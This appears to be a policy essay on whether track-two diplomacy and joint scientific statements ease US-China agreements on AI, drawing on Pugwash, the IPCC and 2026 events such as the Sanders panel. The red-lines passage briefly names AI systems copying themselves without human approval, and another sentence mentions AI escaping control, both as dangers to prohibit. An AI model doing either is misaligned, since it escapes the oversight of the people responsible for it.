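The clearest case of an unofficial proposal becoming policy came from a workshop in Washington in October 1991. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, suggested to a Soviet deputy minister that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Neff then published the idea in The New York Times, and it won support from officials in the Clinton administration and Pete Domenici, a Republican senator. From 1993 to 2013, 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. But few hostile columnists would have had much to attack, because the Cold War was ending when Neff made the suggestion and the plan gave Americans cheap fuel and fewer Russian warheads.

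### Climate contacts before Copenhagen

Americans and Chinese tried something similar on climate change. The Guardian reported in May 2009 that a group of prominent Republicans and Democrats had made two private visits to China in the last months of George W. Bush's presidency. The group included John Holdren, who became Barack Obama's science adviser. The two sides had a draft memorandum on joint action by March 2009 but never signed it.

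That July the two governments signed their own memorandum on climate and energy. Participants had moved into government and an official text on the same subject followed within months, which is about as much as a track-two organiser can hope for. Still, a new president who cared about climate change would probably have sought an agreement with China anyway. The memorandum mostly promised cooperation, and it did not stop the two governments from clashing in Copenhagen in December. Because the track-two talks were private, they can't have improved press coverage while they were under way.

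### Dialogues on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has run a separate dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University since 2019. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, discussed AI risks with Xi Jinping in person in 2023. That November, AI was on the agenda of a summit between Biden and Xi for the first time.

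*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes these unofficial talks alongside the official talks in Geneva and the nuclear understanding reached in Lima. It presents the unofficial talks as complementing the official ones but does not trace any official wording to the unofficial talks.

Two official commitments that might show the influence of track-two dialogues have other possible sources. The nuclear statement from Lima repeated a commitment that the US had published in 2022, so American officials already had a text. Xi's call in July 2026 to keep AI "always under human control" resembles the scientists' language. But the Chinese government had used nearly the same phrase in October 2023, the month of the International Dialogues' first statement, so it is unlikely to have borrowed the phrase from them.

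The incident channel of September 2026 is the most promising candidate for track-two influence. Xiao Qian, whose university runs the dialogue with Brookings, had recommended better communication about major AI incidents four months earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has a project to build a communications system that would keep working in a crisis. In the institute's commentary *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) welcomed a line on AI risk as part of a habit of talking. But hotlines between rivals are an old idea, and Scott Bessent could have thought of one without a workshop. Drafts or interviews with his staff might show where the idea came from.

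Experts outside government have also tried to work out what governments could usefully discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people, so the comparison is a useful guide to proposals that officials could defend at home.

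But the comparison quickly went out of date because it drew heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked before the paper appeared. Proposals prepared in advance don't need favorable press coverage, but their use still depends on which government is in office at the time.

It is also unclear whether the Soviet precedent applies to China. Evangelista asks whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders would follow their advice over the objections of the security establishment. He also points out that American and Soviet scientists had few other contacts during the Cold War, which made their meetings special. Chinese and American researchers often write papers together, so another meeting between them is less remarkable to officials and reporters.

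### Privacy and the press

Participants in these dialogues have good reasons to want privacy. An American who publicly suggests that inspectors could visit a data centre six times a year may see the number in a headline, but in private can find out whether Chinese experts would take it seriously. Officials benefit too. In 1965 British diplomats learned that the State Department sent no official representative to Pugwash so that it could more easily "disown" an unsatisfactory meeting, though it discreetly briefed the Americans who went. The physicist Alvin Weinberg thought the conferences were most useful as "informal sounding boards" for ideas that were not yet policy.

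Track-two dialogues could partly ease the fear that makes officials drop proposals before anyone sees them, because officials can test an idea through someone else and abandon it without political damage. If they adopt it, however, they have to defend it in public, and the private talks will have done nothing to prepare readers or senators. By then the secrecy may have become a reason for suspicion, as it did in 1961.

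Publicizing a dialogue's conclusions can also be risky. At the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, in Czechoslovakia, Pugwash announced that one of its working groups unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior adviser on the Soviet Union, called the outcome a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Feld replied that talking to influential Soviet scientists was worth giving Moscow a small propaganda advantage. Thompson, who had to defend American policy, was not persuaded. At the next conference, in Venice, Feld took a position closer to the government's, but Thompson still complained about the conference's statements.

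The seismic project avoided some of this trouble because reporters could film it. Viewers could see American instruments on Soviet ground, so they did not have to decide whether a joint declaration favoured Moscow. Von Hippel and his co-authors concluded that demonstrations and visits attract far more attention than papers do.

An AI equivalent of NRDC's seismic project might have American and Chinese engineers check each other's claims about a training run, with journalists present. Bucknall and colleagues already regard research on verification as one of the safer areas for cooperation. Such an exercise would be harder to arrange than the seismic project, because seismometers revealed little of military value and a data centre could reveal a great deal. NRDC's chairman also had connections in the Reagan administration that helped get its equipment through export rules.

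### People who already agree

A common objection to track two is that it attracts people who already want an agreement. If so, a friendly meeting is weak evidence that the two countries could agree. The early history of Pugwash offers some support for this objection. In a survey by Eugene Rabinowitch, one of its founders, 13 of the 66 members of the US National Academy of Sciences who replied opposed the meetings because they distrusted Soviet intentions. A survey of British scientists found 48 percent in favour of Pugwash, 27 percent against and 25 percent indifferent. Evidently many scientists were sceptical, and they had little reason to attend.

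The objection matters most for the political risk of a deal, because senators learn little from the endorsement of a scientist who was always going to give it. It matters much less for the supply of proposals. Neff's plan for the uranium would have worked equally well if everyone at the workshop had agreed with him, because a Republican senator could easily judge its merits.

One remedy is to invite people whom sceptics trust. The Brookings dialogue took this approach under John Allen, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan. In 1960 the Ford Foundation similarly told the American Pugwash group that it should replace its leaders with more "reliable" people before expecting money.

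However, the remedy can cause suspicion on the other side. In 1967, after The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly financed many private organisations, Feld and his colleagues worried more about looking like a front for Washington than they had about looking like one for Moscow. One of them recalled turning away a would-be participant who was reportedly paid entirely by the agency.

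## Whether joint scientific statements have softened the effect

Private talks leave newspaper readers and senators unprepared for a deal with a rival, but scientists can also address them directly. A joint scientific statement is a public finding or warning from scientists in several countries, including rival ones. In principle, it lets readers hear the same message from both sides. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders came close to testing this idea directly, using a panel instead of a signed text.

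### A panel at the Capitol

Sanders chaired the discussion on the evening of 29 April with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, and two Chinese scholars. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Xue and Zeng joined by video at 7 a.m. Beijing time.

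All four agreed that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was not exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng argued that perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible, so the aim should be to make it as safe as possible before going further. Xue called the story of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and wanted "safe zones" where their scientists could develop safety standards and protocols together.

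Readers of hostile outlets learned little of this, because several of the attacks appeared before anyone had spoken. Fox News reported in advance that Sanders was "drawing scrutiny for cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". Republican congressman Pat Harrigan complained there that Sanders wanted to give China a say in how America handles AI, days after Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the startup Manus. Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, collected warnings from investor Marc Andreessen and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called the Chinese guests "CCP-backed academics".

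Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also attacked first, accusing Sanders on X of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and comparing this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez (Domino Theory, *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*). Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

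Criticism also came from outside the right. The Washington Post headlined an editorial "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", and Pekingnology notes that the editorial singled out the Chinese panellists' case for involving the United Nations. Most critics objected to the guests rather than their science. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox that he respected Sanders' concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He objected to discussing them with the Chinese Communist Party.

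Some of the coverage was also wrong. The headline of Joe Grogan's Townhall column, *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026), places the two men in Washington, though both joined by video from China. Grogan, a former Trump adviser, quoted nothing they said. He described the event as part of a campaign to stop America building data centres, and called the campaign surrender. Sanders does want to pause data centre construction. The column appeared on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing discussing AI with Xi, which Grogan didn't mention.

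Other outlets reported the discussion straightforwardly, including Semafor, Broadband Breakfast and Axios (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*), so their readers could find the scientists' argument. But a joint warning can soften hostile coverage only if hostile outlets print it or their readers see it elsewhere, and there is little sign that either has happened.

### What the talks owed to the panel

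On 6 May, a week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Bessent might lead official AI talks with China (Reuters, *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026)). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks. In July, as officials prepared the first round, Sanders wrote that people had told him three months earlier how wrong he was, and that the two governments were now doing what he had urged, adding "Better late than never" (Webull, *Bernie Sanders Says Critics Were Wrong After Report Reveals US-China AI Talks*).

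He was entitled to point out the inconsistency, but the order of events doesn't show that the panel helped, because the idea of discussing AI safety at the summit predated it. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Sanders told the audience he was "surprised and delighted" to see AI safety apparently on the summit's agenda already.

The talks also have more likely causes. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and banks and governments hurried to repair their systems. White House officials told Laurie Chen of Reuters that such models made a "channel of communication" with China essential. A source briefed on China's outreach also told Chen that Beijing had proposed a formal dialogue led by Bessent and a Chinese vice finance minister. Alarm over Mythos and the Chinese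 proposal would explain the talks even if Sanders had no influence.

Bessent did not change his mind in those two weeks either. In an interview published on 24 April, which Climateer Invest's *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026) reprints, he said that losing in AI would mean "game over" and that he wanted stable relations with China. On 14 May he told CNBC that the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. He credited the American lead for China's interest, doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead, and promised to put "U.S. values" into the rules and export them (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). As in his attack on Sanders, he objected to another country setting the standard, and he thought that America would set it in official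 talks.

The panel doesn't seem to have reassured wary senators. When reporters asked about the proposed channel in May, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and expected it to steal intellectual property, though he may never have watched the panel. The panel may still have had a small effect, if the row showed the White House how weak the attacks were or a Treasury official borrowed Xue's idea of safe zones. No memo or official's recollection showing such an effect has come to light.

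### Pauling's petition

In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing. More than 9,000 scientists in over 40 countries, including the Soviet Union, had signed it. They warned that fallout from each test would harm people everywhere and lead to more children with serious birth defects, and they asked for an international agreement to stop the tests.

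President Eisenhower had already said that an earlier, American version of Pauling's petition looked like "almost an organized affair". In 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee summoned Pauling and demanded to know who had collected the signatures. The signatories' names were public, but he refused to identify his helpers because he feared they would suffer for it. The subcommittee eventually stopped pursuing the names and did not charge him with contempt, but it published a report that placed him at the centre of communist peace campaigns. Thomas Dodd, who presided, investigated the Pugwash conferences in 1961.

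Newspapers also attacked Pauling, who spent much of the 1960s suing several of them and the magazine National Review for libel, mostly without success. In October 1963 the Nobel committee announced that he had won the Peace Prize, on the day the partial test ban came into force. Life magazine called the award "a weird insult from Norway". By then the Senate had approved the treaty by a large majority, accepting the policy Pauling had asked for even though much of the press still despised him.

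Pauling's petition did not visibly soften the press coverage, but it may have helped the test ban treaty by adding to public alarm about fallout, which Evangelista credits with making governments act. Radioactive milk and the Japanese fishermen sickened by an American test in 1954 also spread that alarm.

Eisenhower and Dodd asked who had organised the opinion, which let them avoid asking whether it was correct. People have asked the same question about opposition to AI. In the spring of 2026 Sam Lyman, a former adviser to Bessent, argued in a report that actors linked to China were amplifying the American backlash against data centres. According to Domino Theory, Samm Sacks thought it more likely that Chinese state media were exploiting complaints Americans already had. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought that telling hundreds of millions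 of people that Beijing had paid for their opinions was "not a winning political message".

### Scientists whom governments choose

A few months after Pauling delivered his petition, a much smaller group of scientists had a much quicker effect. In July 1958 the Western powers and the Soviet bloc sent official teams of experts to Geneva to work out whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. On 21 August the teams reported that about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year.

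The comparison favors the experts, because governments were already considering a ban when they sent them to Geneva. The joint report gave negotiators a shared starting point, and senators could not dismiss it as the work of naive volunteers. But data from American underground tests that October showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. When the US presented the new figures in January 1959, the Soviet side accused it of going back on an agreed text, and American opponents of a ban gained a scientific argument. This contributed to the dispute over how many inspections were enough, which lasted until 1963.

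The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties governments more closely to scientific findings. Governments nominate experts and elect a bureau of scientists, which chooses authors from among the nominees. The authors write reports of a thousand pages or more. Delegates from member governments then approve the short *Summary for Policymakers* line by line, by consensus. The authors attend and can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

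In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over a sentence about whether people were changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording, and the meeting ended with "a discernible human influence on global climate". The procedure is slow, but it means that every government, including the oil exporters, has agreed to the sentence. It also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, they cut charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income.

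Government approval didn't spare the scientists hostile coverage. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the IPCC in The Wall Street Journal of "a major deception on global warming". He targeted Ben Santer, who was easier to attack than 100 governments. Santer was the lead author of the chapter behind the Madrid sentence, and had revised the chapter after the meeting to reflect reviewers' comments. His colleagues replied that the changes followed the rules. The accusation came a year before the Senate voted on the Byrd-Hagel resolution, and sceptics repeated it for years.

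Approval also doesn't bind the governments that give it. In October 2018 the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait joined the consensus on an IPCC summary about 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, they refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. Similarly, in 2001 George W. Bush asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions, was told they were broadly right, and still kept the US out of the Kyoto Protocol.

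### What people do with a consensus

Researchers have run many experiments on telling people that scientists agree, nearly all of them about climate change. The message is a single sentence, usually that 97 percent of climate scientists think people are causing global warming. The theory behind these experiments, the "gateway belief model", is that people who learn of the agreement will revise their own beliefs about the climate, then worry more, and then support action.

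The widest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 10,527 people recruited online to read a neutral text, a message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree humans are causing climate change, or the same message with the addition that 88 percent of them call climate change a crisis.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97 percent message (standard deviations) |
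|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening and that people cause it | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, possibly zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect of 0.47 would move a person at the median past about 18 percent of the population, and an effect of 0.10 would move them past about 4 percent. People learned the fact and changed their own beliefs slightly, but did not change what they wanted governments to do. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

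The message worked better on people who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists, mostly because their views had more room to change, and it did not backfire on conservatives. The samples were volunteers and not representative of their countries, and reading a message once is weak exposure. An earlier review, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022), combined 43 experiments and found a similar drop in effect size, from 0.55 for perceived agreement to 0.12 for factual beliefs.

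These experiments show people only the scientists' message, but hostile coverage also gives them a rebuttal. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested both on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. The 97 percent message alone raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 points. Estimates fell by about 9 points in a group that read only about a petition claiming that 31,000 American scientists saw no convincing evidence of a human-made catastrophe. Among people who read both, estimates barely changed.

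A warning preserved part of the effect. When people first read that some groups try to mislead the public about scientific agreement, the consensus message still raised their estimates of it by about 6 points. The gain was about 13 points when they also read that fewer than 1 percent of the petition's signatories had a background in climate science and that the list had included fake names, including a Spice Girl's.

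An open petition with self-selected signatories was enough to cancel the effect of a well-established consensus until somebody explained who had signed it. Supporters of an AI agreement who collect signatures should expect their opponents to explain who signed theirs.

### AI reports and open statements

AI has no equivalent of the 97 percent consensus among climate scientists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Opinion has probably shifted since, but an accurate message then would have been that about half the field saw a serious danger, which is unlikely to persuade people as much as near-unanimity does.

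The climate experiments may also target the wrong belief. Most Americans already want AI companies to slow down, but many doubt that China would keep a bargain. A warning that AI could escape control may make voters more open to a deal without giving them any reason to think that Beijing would let inspectors into a data centre.

The closest AI equivalent of an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 30 governments nominated advisers. China's nominee for the 2024 interim version was Zeng Yi. Governments cannot veto individual lines, as IPCC delegates can, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The US backed the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second, in February 2026.

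American conservative outlets seem largely to have ignored both editions. Nobody has counted the coverage, but neither edition drew anything like the reaction to the Sanders panel. A long survey of evidence, without a proposal or a politician attached, gives a columnist little to attack and little reason to mention it. The first edition came out in the week that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. Even The Guardian, a sympathetic newspaper, led one of its stories with Bengio's worry that DeepSeek's progress could heighten the risks by tightening the race, and treated the scientific findings as comment on that news.

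The International Dialogues on AI Safety have published a statement after each main meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The New York Times covered their Venice statement that September without hostility. Conservative outlets seem to have given the statements little attention. Xue and Zeng both signed the Beijing text alongside Hinton and Bengio. The Fox story two years later described the two men's government committees but did not mention that they had signed it.

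In October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Xue and Zeng signed again, joined by Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Many headlines were about Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, who also signed. Critics called the ban vague or unworkable, but the Chinese signatories caused no scandal.

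Six months later the same two Chinese scholars gave much the same warning beside Tegmark, and critics treated it as a Chinese influence operation. This time the host was a socialist senator with a bill to freeze data centres, and the event was held at the Capitol. Hostile outlets seem to have reacted more to the host than to the Chinese scientists or their message, as research on elite cues would predict. The comparison is imperfect because one name among thousands is easier to miss than a speaker on screen, and the disputes over chips and spying had worsened in the meantime. According to Axios, Tegmark told the panel's audience that he had seen a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" emerging. Repeating the event with Bannon as host would be an easy way to test whether the choice of host explains the reaction.

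The newest body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, who include two Americans and two Chinese, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The US and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. News reports led with the American objection, so in this case the hostility came from a government and the press repeated it. Critics could have attacked such a body as "globalist" well before Trump used the word in September.

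| Source | Who chose the scientists | Who controlled the wording | Hostile reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauling petition, 1958 | They chose themselves | Pauling and colleagues | Senate investigation, years of newspaper attacks |
| IPCC summaries | Scientists, from government nominees | Governments, line by line | Attacks on individual authors |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with government advisers | The authors | Little, but the US withdrew its backing |
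| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers | The signatories | Little |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | They chose themselves | The organisers | Criticism of the idea, not the Chinese names |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | UN Secretary-General and member states | The panel | Opposition from the US government |
| Sanders panel, 2026 | Sanders | No joint text | Attacks on the host and the Chinese guests |

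Having governments appoint the experts doesn't prevent hostile coverage, and in the UN's case it attracted some. But it lets a negotiator cite a text that the other government has approved, as American and Soviet negotiators did with the Geneva report. The Chinese government doesn't have to answer for a statement that Xue signed as a professor. Self-selected signatories are faster and can go further, because no government can remove a call for a ban. But readers who distrust them can easily dismiss their statement by saying that only people who wanted a ban would sign.

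Scientists could also persuade sceptics by publishing results that others can check. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's, a comparison that did not require the two laboratories to sign a joint statement.

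Singer thinks the US and Chinese governments should start by comparing testing methods while withholding sensitive details. He rejects any exchange of chips for safety promises. A senator as wary as Blumenthal could accept such a comparison without trusting China.

Chinese scientists would probably be most persuasive to American sceptics when they reported something awkward for their own side. At the Capitol, Xue described China's rules as a balanced system that "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". A joint paper naming both a Chinese and an American model that had failed a safety test would be much harder for Fox News to present as propaganda, but also harder for Xue to sign.
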